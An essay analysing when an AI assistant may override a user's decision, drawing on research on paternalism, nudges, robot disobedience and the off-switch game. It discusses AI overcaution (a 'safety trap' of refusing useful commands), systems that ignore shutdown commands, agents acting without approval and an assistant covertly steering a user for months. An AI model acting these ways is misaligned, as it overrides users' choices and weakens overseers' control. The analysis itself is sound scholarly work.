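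*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a large trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a gap between what people chose and how satisfied they were. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o, a popular chatbot model at the time. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The researchers also varied whether the model gave especially cautious or practical advice, and whether it knew the participant's personal details. Two to three weeks later, they asked people whether they had followed the advice and measured their well-being again.

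About 76 percent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60 percent of the control group, who had talked about hobbies and also received some suggestions. More than 60 percent followed even high-stakes advice. Access to personal details raised the share who followed the advice from 74 to 78 percent. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group immediately after the conversation, but there was no difference in well-being at the follow-up.

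So people's willingness to act on advice is poor evidence that it helps them. The trial does not show that the advice was useless, because even the control group talked to a chatbot. People who followed advice reported larger gains in well-being, but this was equally true in the control group, and motivated people may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The participants reported their own behaviour after a single conversation, and an extra filter removed harmful replies. The results may not apply to newer models, to people in crisis or to people who consult an assistant every day.

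Other evidence suggests that people's approval of an adviser is an equally poor guide. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular Reddit replies for effectiveness and warmth. Advice can earn such ratings and still leave people no happier. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a model every day for five days. Some used a model with access to their earlier conversations or a profile of them, and others used one with neither. Changes in how close people felt to the AI, and in how competent and useful they found it, came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. The saver may therefore come to trust an assistant more each week even if it has gained no information about what is good for her.

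### AI designed to promote flourishing

*Positive Alignment* (May 2026), a paper whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes AI that actively supports human and ecological flourishing while staying safe and cooperative. It compares current AI safety work to a psychology that studies only illness. A system can avoid every listed harm and still flatter or distract its users. The paper notes that research on flourishing covers physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, and that the importance of each varies between cultures and individuals.

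This resembles a list of outside goods, and the paper recognises the risk of paternalism. A system might contain hidden values, push everyone towards a few ways of living and present this as kindness. Its remedy is to let users and communities decide what the system should aim for. A user could choose a system that simply obeys her or one that holds her to her long-term goals. The paper contrasts such *consented guidance* with *technocratic imposition*, in which others define or enforce a person's goals for her.

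Consented guidance is close to Ben-Moshe's internal paternalism, with the advantage that the user has stated her standard in advance. A list of goods can still help by suggesting things she has neglected, such as friends she no longer sees, as long as she may decline the suggestion. It is less clear what the system should do when she changes her mind. The saver may ask her assistant in January to protect her retirement, then tell it in June to forget retirement and buy the shares. Her earlier request is good evidence of what she valued then. But she may have learned something since, or come to care about something new, and a system that always enforced the older goal could impose one she no longer holds.

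## Weighing the expected gain against the loss of choice

The saver's assistant may have good reason to think that the investment would be bad for her by her own standards. It could still be wrong about this transfer, and she loses something when it overrules her even if it is right. A decider can compare these considerations with a simple rule, which is to override only if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L* + *A*

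- *p* is the chance that the choice is a mistake.
- *G* is what the person gains if someone stops a mistake.
- *L* is what she loses if someone stops a sound choice.
- *A* is the cost to her of being overruled, whether or not she was mistaken.

By the same rule, an override is justified only if *p* > (*L* + *A*) / (*G* + *L*), where *p* is the chance that the choice is a mistake. Suppose stopping a mistake saves $5,000 (*G*) and stopping a sound choice costs $1,000 (*L*). If being overruled does no harm in itself (*A* = 0), the chance of a mistake must exceed one in six. If that harm is valued at $2,000, the chance must exceed one in two. If it is valued at $5,000 or more, even certainty that the choice is a mistake does not justify an override.

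### The savings example in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 customers each order a transfer like the saver's, and 2 percent of them would regret it. A detector catches 90 percent of the transfers that customers would regret and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It therefore produces 1,800 correct flags and 4,900 wrong ones. Only 27 percent of its flags are correct, because customers would regret so few of the transfers.

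If the bank blocks every flagged transfer, it saves 1,800 customers $5,000 each and costs 4,900 customers $1,000 each. The net gain is $4.1 million before counting *A*. Since the bank overrules 6,700 people, the gain disappears if being overruled costs each of them more than about $612.

The bank could instead delay flagged transfers for a day. Suppose some customers reconsider during the delay, which prevents 60 percent of the flagged mistakes, and each wrong flag costs $50. The delay then saves $5.4 million and costs $245,000, so it does better than blocking even if *A* is zero. The comparison changes if the detector wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of sound transfers.

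| Sound transfers flagged | Wrong flags | Net gain from blocking, before *A* | Net gain from a one-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,900 | $4.1 million | $5.2 million |
| 0.1% | 98 | $8.9 million | $5.4 million |

With the better detector, 95 percent of flags are correct and blocking comes out $3.5 million ahead of a delay. If *A* is zero for a delay, delaying is now better only if the harm of being overruled is worth more than about $1,850 per flagged customer. As wrong flags disappear, the term for sound choices shrinks to zero and the rule becomes *G* > *A*. The risk of error is then no longer an argument against blocking, and the decision depends on how much weight autonomy gets.

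The example treats regret as the sign of a mistake, which is only roughly right. Someone who takes a good bet and loses may regret it without having chosen badly, so a detector trained on regret would also flag good bets.

It also assumes that the bank would use the delay instead of the block. Grossmann (2025), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, tested whether people make that substitution. In his experiment, a player faces 25 boxes and earns $20 for each one he opens, but one box wipes out all his earnings. Members of the American public could cap the number of boxes a player could open, and some could also make the player wait a day before deciding. They expected waiting to make the average player more cautious, yet those who imposed the wait set caps just as strict as the others did. A decider may therefore add a delay to a ban, so that the person faces both.

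Grossmann also notes that a mandatory wait burdens people who have already thought through their decision. In the savings example, delaying all 100,000 transfers would avoid $6 million in losses by preventing 1,200 mistakes, but it would cost the other customers $4.9 million. Most of the benefit of the targeted delay therefore depends on the detector.

### How much people mind being overruled

*Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) comes close to isolating *A* because it removes doubt about whether the person is making a mistake. It reports two experiments with more than 14,000 Americans. Each participant learned that another person was about to choose an even chance of $10 or nothing over a certain $4, but had the odds wrong and would prefer the $4 if he knew them. Only about a third were willing to take the choice away from him, while more than 80 percent were willing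 to tell him the true odds. It made little difference whether he had miscalculated or someone had misinformed him.

Some of those who refused were not defending his freedom. When participants had to choose a payment for him themselves, about 30 percent picked the gamble, which pays more on average. They may have thought that blocking it would not help him. The researchers estimate that 34 percent of participants respect freedom of choice even when restricting it would help, and that 53 percent judge an intervention only by its effect on welfare. People who agree on *p* and *G* may therefore still disagree about whether to override a choice.

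Economists have also tried to measure the value of choosing in money. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that most of their subjects valued the right to decide beyond any practical benefit it brought them. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, developed a simpler method:

1. A participant chooses between pairs of lotteries until the researchers can identify two that she considers equally good.
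2. She says how much she would pay to choose between those two herself, rather than let another person choose for her.

Because the participant likes both lotteries equally, choosing can't get her a better one, so the amount she would pay to choose measures the value of the choice itself. On average, the 1,422 participants would pay 5 percent of the lottery's value to choose. About 54 percent would pay to choose, and this group would pay 14 percent on average. Another 27 percent would pay to *avoid* choosing.

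For a $10,000 transfer, 5 percent would be $500, slightly less than the $612 at which blocking stops being worthwhile with the weaker detector. For the people who value choice, 14 percent would be $1,400, well above that threshold. But small lotteries are weak evidence about life savings. The saver's *A* is also probably higher than the participants', because they gave up a choice between things they liked equally, while the assistant would be overriding a decision she has already made.

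When the alternative was a coin toss rather than another person, the average payment fell by half. People may mind less when no other human's judgement replaces their own. But an assistant that blocks a transfer because it has judged its owner mistaken is more like the person than the coin, since a coin toss involves no judgement of anyone's competence.

An AI system that chose its own value for *A* might set it too low. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), people chose autonomy in 54 percent of low-stakes scenarios and 46 percent of high-stakes ones. The newest models tested from OpenAI, Google and Meta never chose it, in roughly 80 trials per model at each level. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did. Later models may behave differently, but a system's value for *A* still needs checking against the value people place on autonomy.

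### Why a helpful system might disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who repeatedly gives orders to a robot, to study when the robot should follow them. How good an action is for her depends on its features, such as cost and speed, and on how much weight she gives each. She knows these weights, but the robot doesn't. She usually orders the best action but sometimes makes an error, and she makes serious errors less often than minor ones.

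After each order, the robot updates its estimate of her preferences from everything she has ordered. It then takes the action that scores best by that estimate, even if she ordered something else. This can serve her better than obedience, because her errors vary while her interests stay the same. If she has ordered a vegetarian lunch 99 times and then taps the beef burger next to it on the screen, the robot can guess that her finger slipped.

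Milli and colleagues prove that, in this model, a robot can do better for her than her own orders would only if it sometimes disobeys. They also prove that if the robot's model of her is correct, the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that blind obedience is best only if she never errs. The more errors she makes, the more she eventually gains from a disobedient robot, although it learns more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence. Eventually the robot follows her orders only when they are already the best ones, so they no longer affect what it does.

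These results depend on a correct model. Suppose the saver's assistant models her interests as a weighted mix of return and risk, and leaves out her love of an invention. No weighting of the two could explain her order, so the assistant would treat it as an error. Milli and colleagues found in simulations that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about disobeys too often, and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more than it needs to, but still does better than a blindly obedient one. It is therefore safer for a model to include too many possible motives than too few.

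The researchers also propose a test for motives missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how many of them the model can explain individually. If many can't be explained, the robot concludes that the model is probably incomplete and keeps obeying. The researchers recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, though eventually they should decide intelligently when to obey.

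Later work supports this caution. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained AI helpers for a building game using eight models of human behaviour. Helpers trained with models of people as rational or nearly rational did worst. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a system with a wrong model of someone's values may ignore a command to shut down. A safeguard against one kind of modelling error does not prevent the others.

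A system can also have the wrong goal. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide dog that may refuse a dangerous command, such as stepping into traffic. The dog earns a point for refusing a harmful command and loses one for refusing a harmless command, but earns nothing when its handler arrives. It would therefore score highest in what the paper calls a *safety trap*, where the handler stays safe but never reaches the destination. In the model, a handler can avoid the trap by insisting on commands that lead to the destination, if there are any. An assistant that earned credit for every loss it prevented, but none for what the saver achieved, would have the same incentive to keep her from making progress.

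### Why uncertainty favours deference

A system that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let her decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a person. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action, which she can approve or prevent by switching the robot off.

Suppose the assistant is considering whether to block the saver's transfer. It estimates a 60 percent chance that blocking would leave her 10 points better off and a 40 percent chance that it would leave her 10 points worse off. These numbers are also invented.

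1. If the assistant blocks the transfer immediately, the expected result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it does nothing, the result is 0.
2. If it proposes the block and she always knows whether blocking would help, she accepts only when it would. The expected result is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the assistant should let her decide.
3. If she judges wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, the result falls to 6 − 10*e*. Letting her decide is still better than blocking as long as she errs less than 40 percent of the time.
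4. If the assistant becomes 95 percent sure that blocking would help, blocking scores 9 and letting her decide scores 9.5 − 10*e*. It now defers only if she errs less than 5 percent of the time.

In this simple case, the assistant defers only if she is wrong less often than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve:

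incentive to defer = *σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *c*

Here *μ* is the value the robot expects the action to have, and *σ*² measures its uncertainty about that value. *r* is how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's true value, and *c* is the chance that she will go against the robot's best guess. Deference is worthwhile when the result is positive. It stops being worthwhile when the robot is confident and the person's decisions have little to do with what is good for her. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

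Designers can't solve the problem just by making a system more uncertain about what people want, because a system with no information about that is useless. The loss from this uncertainty grows with the number of actions the system can choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the off-switch game to other beliefs and other kinds of human error. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that the 2017 paper represents an irrational person as someone who picks the worst option. They instead model people who reason well within limited abilities, and prove that a system will stay under such a person's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants.

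The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code that deletes some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

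| User's system | Result of running old code | Result of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. A perfectly rational user is therefore better off when the assistant sometimes acts without her approval.

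Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that knows everything the user knows never needs to defer. But if it can tell her everything it has observed, she can make every decision with no loss. This supports informing the saver rather than blocking her, as long as she can understand the information and use it well. Partial communication is less dependable and can make the assistant defer *less*.

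These models give no independent weight to *A*. In both versions of the game, an action has the same value whether the person approves it or the robot takes it without asking. Deferring to the person is useful only because the person knows something or judges well, so the case for it weakens as machines learn more. Anyone who thinks a competent adult should decide even when the machine knows better needs a reason from outside the models.

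### Irreversible outcomes and learning from mistakes

Milli and her co-authors treat each decision as independent of the next, but real choices often close off later ones. This can justify a temporary override when a permanent one would fail the test. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a transfer is a mistake, and the company's audited accounts, due tomorrow, will show whether it is. Using the earlier figures, a permanent block has an expected gain of $500 and an expected cost of $900. Holding the transfer for a day has nearly the same expected gain but costs only about $45. If nobody will know more tomorrow, the delay needs some other justification.

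Overrides can be irreversible too. If the company stops taking investors on Friday, a week's delay amounts to a refusal. A decider should ask whether the person could recover from her choice and whether she could recover from the override.

When the possible loss is enormous, the rule can justify overriding on very little evidence. If a climber's death counts as a loss of $10 million and the other costs stay at $1,000 and $612, stopping a climb is worthwhile when the chance of a fatal mistake is greater than about 1 in 6,200. Someone using the rule could reach Dworkin's conclusion that mountaineering should stay legal only by giving *A* a very large value, and the decision would then depend on a number that nobody has measured.

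People can learn from their mistakes, which usually counts against an override. If losing $500 would teach a young investor to read a company's accounts, and so save her $3,000 later, protecting her from the loss makes her $2,500 worse off. This reason is strongest when the mistake is small, recoverable, and one the person can understand afterwards. It is much weaker when the loss would leave her with nothing to invest.

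The decider also needs to find out when it is wrong. If a bank blocks every flagged transfer, it never finds out how many would have turned out well, so it can't check its estimate of *p*. It could let a random sample of flagged transfers through and compare the results with its forecasts. Otherwise it may grow more confident without any new evidence that it is right.

### Differences between people, and whether autonomy has a price

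Even when the total gain is positive, the losses may fall on different people from the gains. In the savings example, blocking with the weaker detector harms 4,900 people to help 1,800. The same $5,000 loss may ruin one customer and barely affect another. A model based on most people's motives is also more likely to wrongly flag customers whose motives are unusual.

People also differ in how much they value choosing. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found that a preference for making one's own choices was widespread in nine countries, but its strength varied starkly between them. A bank could let each customer decide how certain it must be before it blocks her transfers. She would then have consented in advance to any block that met that standard. Someone who dislikes making such decisions could ask for more protection without imposing it on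 other customers.

Deciders may instead substitute their own ideals. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) let deciders remove options from people choosing between earlier and later payments. The deciders often removed the impatient options, even when they could have given advice, and believed that this helped. Their choices looked like attempts to make others live up to the deciders' own aspirations. Such a decider could follow the rule carefully and still set *G* too high.

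A deeper doubt is whether *A* belongs in the sum at all. In *Freedom counts* (2025), a survey of 4,902 people in ten countries, an overwhelming majority valued freedom for its own sake. That doesn't show they would accept money for it. If a company intercepted a woman's ballot and corrected her vote, sending her $612 would not make up for it. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so poor customers might sell their choices cheaply, as they might sell other rights under Krier's bargaining scheme.

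Some options may have no common scale. A woman deciding whether to emigrate or stay near her parents may think that neither choice is better, but also that they aren't equally good. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who has to rank such options will look error-prone to a system that learns from her choices, because she may answer differently each time. An assistant could then raise its estimate of *p* because she is torn, although she has made no mistake.

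One alternative to giving the loss of choice a finite weight is *lexical priority*, under which no amount of a lower-ranked good can outweigh a higher-ranked one. Benavoli and colleagues use it to make a system obey a shutdown command however valuable its unfinished task is. A similar priority for a competent person's choices would protect the Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. But if it applied to every choice, it would also forbid delaying the saver's decision by an hour, even when the delay would prevent destitution.

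*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) allows for both approaches. Its economic model divides people's rights over their own decisions into rights that have a price, rights that institutions assign, and rights that institutions protect. Perrier proves that, under certain conditions, a competitive market with these rights is efficient, meaning that nobody could become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The proof holds the assigned and protected rights fixed, so it can't show which rights should have a price.

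The most defensible arrangement is probably to weigh autonomy against the expected gain in routine matters, but protect it in the decisions that matter most to a person's life. A bank can reasonably ask whether a day's delay is worth $50 to a customer, but a hospital shouldn't make the same calculation when a competent patient refuses blood. Many decisions fall between these two, including the transfer of a life's savings, and the formula can't be used to decide which approach applies to them.

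## Choosing the least intrusive means that works

If a large enough gain can outweigh the saver's choice, the decider still has to choose how to intervene. A decider worried about her savings could warn her, make her wait a day or flatly refuse. Public health experts and lawyers have developed ways to compare such measures, mostly with governments in mind.

### The intervention ladder

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007), a British report on when the state may act to protect people's health, arranges policies on a ladder from least to most intrusive. A government needs a stronger justification for a more intrusive policy. The table sets the Council's examples beside measures an AI assistant could take.

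| Rung | Public health example | What the saver's assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, or monitor | Keep watching the situation | Track her transfers without comment |
| Provide information | Encourage people to walk more | Warn her about the company's losses |
| Enable choice | Offer a programme for quitting smoking | Offer a limit that she sets herself |
| Change the default | Serve a healthier side dish unless the customer asks for chips | Redirect the money to a safer fund unless she objects |
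| Add incentives | Give tax breaks for bicycles | Offer a bonus for keeping the money in savings |
| Add disincentives | Tax cigarettes | Make her wait a day |
| Restrict choice | Remove unhealthy ingredients from food | Cap the size of the transfer |
| Eliminate choice | Isolate patients with infectious diseases | Refuse the transfer |

Isolating infectious patients protects other people, so it isn't paternalism. A measure's rung depends on how much it intrudes, not on the reason for it. The Council adds that doing nothing also needs a justification, because it can leave people to suffer preventable harm.

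The ladder goes with a test of proportionality, which European courts also use to judge restrictions on rights. A proportionate measure is:

- *suitable*, meaning that it is likely to achieve its aim;
- *necessary*, meaning that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim well enough;
- *balanced*, meaning that the aim is important enough to justify the measure.

A warning intrudes less than a refusal, but if warnings change almost nobody's mind, a refusal may still be the least intrusive means that works. It can still fail the test of balance, because the only measure that works may be worse than the harm it prevents.

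Critics doubt that the ladder measures the right thing. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that the Council treats every intervention as a loss of autonomy, when some increase it. A smoker who quits with the help of a public programme may have more control over his life than before. *Snakes and ladders* argues that the ladder is likely to lead to poor decisions. The ladder ranks measures by type regardless of size, so a one-cent tax on cigarettes is on a higher rung than a default that puts a tenth of someone's wages into a pension. The Council describes the ladder as a tool for comparison, not a formula, and it works reasonably well for that limited purpose.

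### What information and nudges achieve

A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that predictably alters people's choices, without forbidding anything or changing incentives much. Labels, reminders and defaults are common examples. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If the outcome follows a bell curve, the average nudged person is ahead of about 67 percent of people who were not nudged.

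Researchers and journals are more likely to publish successes than failures, which inflates such averages. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with statistical models that correct for this. Its estimate of 0.04 means that the average nudged person is ahead of only about 52 percent of people who weren't nudged.

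| Type of nudge | Average effect before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |

The corrected figure for structure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.43. Maier and colleagues also found that effects differ widely between studies, so some nudges may work even though the average is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives this variation much more weight. About 91 percent of the measured effects are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero implies that almost half of all nudges backfire and that most of those failures were never published. But the data would look much the same if most nudges had tiny positive effects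 and a few had large ones. Among nudges that push people in the intended direction, the models imply an average effect between 0.26 and 0.44.

People deciding whether to use a particular nudge need to know whether that nudge works, and they can't learn that from an average over hundreds of different ones. One of the largest effects in the data comes from serving bigger portions in a cafeteria on some days, which has little in common with warning someone about an investment.

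The best evidence on what a typical nudge achieves comes from *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022), which covers every trial by two of the largest US "nudge units", government teams that test such measures. The sample of 126 trials and 23 million people included the failures, so selective publication could not distort it. Nudges in academic journals had increased the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small academic samples. An extra 1.4 people in every 100 may justify sending a cheap letter to a million households, but it would make few savers safer.

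More recent work on the environment is no more encouraging. After a similar correction, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reported *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

A nudge can change behaviour without making people better off. In *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested fuel economy labels on cars and health labels on sugary drinks. They found that the labels reduced purchases of the targeted products but may have lowered welfare. This can happen when a label deters careful buyers who had already considered the risk, while careless buyers ignore it. In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2019) studied letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. The letters did more good than harm, but the usual way of evaluating them leaves out costs to the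 recipients and might overstate the total gain by $620 million. Sending the letters only to households selected by an algorithm would have doubled the gain, so personalisation can increase a nudge's benefit to people as well as its effect on behaviour.

### Defaults that people undo

Automatic enrolment in a workplace pension is the best-known successful nudge. Employees contribute unless they opt out, and early studies found that far more joined. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) examined what happened to the money at nine US firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared employees hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after, about 118,000 in all.

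An estimate in the style of the early studies, based on employees' first year, would have put the average effect at 2.6 percent of income. The full estimate was 0.6 percent. For someone who earns $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300. Choi and colleagues give four reasons for the difference:

1. Employees without automatic enrolment increased their own contributions over time and partly caught up.
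2. Many people refused the automatic increases. In a larger sample of 21 pension plans, only 43 percent accepted the first one, though an earlier study had found 85 percent.
3. Many employees left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions.
4. When employees left a firm, they withdrew 42 percent of the money in their accounts.

Nine firms are a small sample, and other studies are more favourable. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) also found only modest average gains after three years, but automatic enrolment made savings significantly more equal. *Automatic Enrollment and Optimal Defaults in a Second-Best Setting* (Willingham, 2025) found that savings rose persistently under state programmes that enrol workers in individual retirement accounts, and that participants kept their savings after leaving their jobs. But higher default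 contribution rates made people more likely to stop saving altogether, so setting the default too high may harm some of the people it is meant to help.

The small effect is partly a sign that the default respected people's choices, since many employees who wanted their money for something else got it. But if an employee never notices the deduction, a default can hold her money for years without any decision on her part.

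### Limits people choose for themselves

A person who expects to give in to temptation can ask for help in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes a 2020 test of this with about 2,000 American adults. All installed an app that recorded their phone use, and a randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily time limits for other apps. Any change to a limit took effect only the next day, and most participants could not override a limit immediately.

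Setting a limit was optional, but 89 percent of the group set one tight enough to affect them. More than three weeks after the final survey, 78 percent still had one. Over 12 weeks, the group's use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. About half of the saved time went to other phone apps, so total screen time fell by less.

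In another part of the experiment, participants who earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps reduced it by 56 minutes a day. Between three and six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that the payments had weakened a habit. The incentive reduced use more than the limits did, but it requires funding.

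The participants had answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, so a button deep in a phone's settings would probably achieve less. Self-chosen limits also help only people who recognise that they have a problem. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates that poor self-control accounts for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A uniform limit would restrict the first group for little benefit. The researchers suggest that governments could require companies to prompt users to set limits, or to provide default limits that users can switch off.

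A short delay before someone can extend a limit is a compromise. A limit that nobody can relax may stop her from calling a friend in an emergency, but one that she can dismiss with a tap will not restrain her. Some participants in the experiment had to wait two, five or 20 minutes before they could extend a limit. The idea is that temptation fades quickly, so a choice about what to do in five minutes is closer to what the person wants on reflection. My Teens World summarises a six-week study of 280 people who used One Sec, an app that inserts a pause before another app opens. They gave up on opening the other app about 36 percent of the time. Offering an easy way to back out mattered more than the wait, which suggests that a bank's delay would work better if its message included a button to cancel the transfer.

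### Taxes on harm that people overlook

In economics, an *internality* is a cost that people impose on themselves without properly taking it into account. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) say in *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?* that people drink too much soda mainly because they don't know how it affects their health or because they give too little weight to the future. Someone who understands the risk and thinks the drink is worth it isn't making a mistake, however unhealthy the drink is.

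In the simplest models, the best tax equals the harm each drink does to others plus the average harm to themselves that buyers overlook. The average should give more weight to buyers who respond more to price, because a tax can't correct the behaviour of someone who keeps buying the same amount.

Suppose Ben overlooks $1 of harm to his health in every bottle he buys, Ana overlooks nothing, and their drinking harms nobody else. Each buys one bottle fewer a month for every 10 cents added to the price. Without a tax, Ben buys ten bottles a month that he would skip if he counted the harm. His loss on those ten ranges from almost nothing for the one he values most to almost $1 for the one he values least, so it averages 50 cents a bottle.

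| Tax per bottle | Ben's monthly loss from drinking too much | Ana's monthly loss from drinking too little | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $0 | $5.00 |
| 50 cents | $1.25 | $1.25 | $2.50 |
| $1 | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

The average overlooked harm is 50 cents a bottle, and a tax of that amount produces the smallest total loss. But the tax is too high for Ana, who gives up five bottles that she was right to want and pays an extra 50 cents for every bottle she still buys. The government can return the tax payments to her, but she still goes without those five bottles. Ben still drinks five bottles too many because the tax is too low for him.

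Poorer people drink more soda, so they would pay more of a soda tax. Americans with household incomes below $25,000 got about 200 calories a day from sugary drinks, compared with 117 for those above $75,000. Allcott and colleagues note that poorer people's health may also benefit more, and conclude that the benefits of soda taxes probably exceed the costs.

An AI system that could estimate the harm each buyer overlooks could charge Ben $1 and Ana nothing, which would eliminate both losses. But it would have to monitor them closely, and Ben couldn't easily tell whether his higher price reflected his mistakes or how much he was willing to pay.

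### Why personalised steering breaks the ladder

In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term *hypernudge* for steering that relies on large amounts of data and adapts to each person. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level gives every customer the same nudge, and can't rearrange the shelves as one of them reaches for the cake. Software can do the equivalent in a continuous loop:

1. It observes how a person responds to what it shows her.
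2. It changes the order, wording or timing of her options to make the response its operator wants more likely.
3. It uses data from many other people to predict what will work on someone like her, and then repeats the process.

A hypernudge can give whoever uses it more control than an open ban would, even though it would rank near the bottom of the Council's ladder. It removes no options and adds no disincentives, and each message may look like information.

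Suppose a bank announces that it will not transfer more than $10,000 to any company less than two years old. Because the rule is public, the saver and her neighbours can complain about it together, and she can ask a regulator to examine it or take her money to another bank. Suppose instead that her assistant spends two months steering her away from the investment, bringing her bad news about young companies when she is tired and cheerful stories about retirement after she talks to her mother. If each day's effort has a 3 percent chance of changing her mind for good, the chance that the steering succeeds within 60 days is 1 − 0.97^60, or about 84 percent. She would probably say that she had changed her own mind, and she would have no refusal to complain about.

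These numbers are invented, and they assume that the daily chance never falls. Nobody has shown that current systems are this effective. In the AI Security Institute's trial, access to personal details made people only slightly more likely to follow a chatbot's advice, but each person had just one conversation. The weak average results for nudges also offer limited reassurance, because a system that tests thousands of messages can discard the ones that don't work on a particular person.

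A ban is worse than steering for a saver who knows about the steering, since she can resist it and invest, which a ban would prevent. A saver who doesn't know has no reason to resist, so the option to invest is of little use to her. Personalisation is not the problem by itself. Diana was glad that her AI trainer nudged her off the couch. If she had switched on the nudges herself, with a clear goal and a way to stop them, they would have been closer to a self-chosen limit than to a hypernudge.

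### Ranking measures on two scales

A decision-maker can deal with this problem by ranking measures by how much choice they remove and how easily the person can notice and resist them. Resisting includes refusing, switching providers and challenging the decision. The table ranks six measures that the saver's assistant could take, assuming the saver can also use another bank.

| Measure | Choice removed | Ease of noticing and resisting |
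|---|---|---|
| Warning with reasons | None | High: she can read it and carry on |
| Limit she sets herself | Little, and at her own request | High: she knows the limit and can change it for the next day |
| Announced one-day delay | Little, unless the offer expires | Fairly high: she can complain or wait |
| Open refusal | Much | Medium: she knows about it and can go elsewhere |
| Silent redirection, such as leaving the company off a list | Little, if she can still find it elsewhere | Low: she has to realise that something is missing |
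| Months of covert personalised persuasion | None | Very low: no single message gives her a reason to object |

When two measures would work equally well, the decider should choose the one that does better on both scales. A warning is therefore better than silent redirection whenever it would be as effective. The scales conflict when the choice is between an open refusal and covert persuasion. The refusal is usually better, because the saver and others can find out if it was a mistake and reverse it. A decider who prefers covert persuasion should have at least as strong a justification as for a ban. It is not enough that the saver can still go ahead if she wants to, because the persuasion works by changing what she wants.

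Being open about an intervention sometimes defeats its purpose. A husband who hides sleeping pills from his suicidal wife can't protect her that way if he tells her where they are. Secrecy may be necessary in such an emergency, but he can limit it to the location of the pills, keep it brief and explain what he did once the danger has passed. An AI assistant that secretly steers a healthy adult's investments for months has no such emergency to justify its secrecy.

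A measure's place on the second scale also depends on what alternatives the person has. The saver can resist an open refusal fairly easily as long as another bank will accept her instructions. If every bank relied on copies of the same AI system, she could see the refusal just as clearly but would have nowhere else to go, so the refusal would need the same justification as a legal ban.

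## Deciding who may override: states, companies or AI systems

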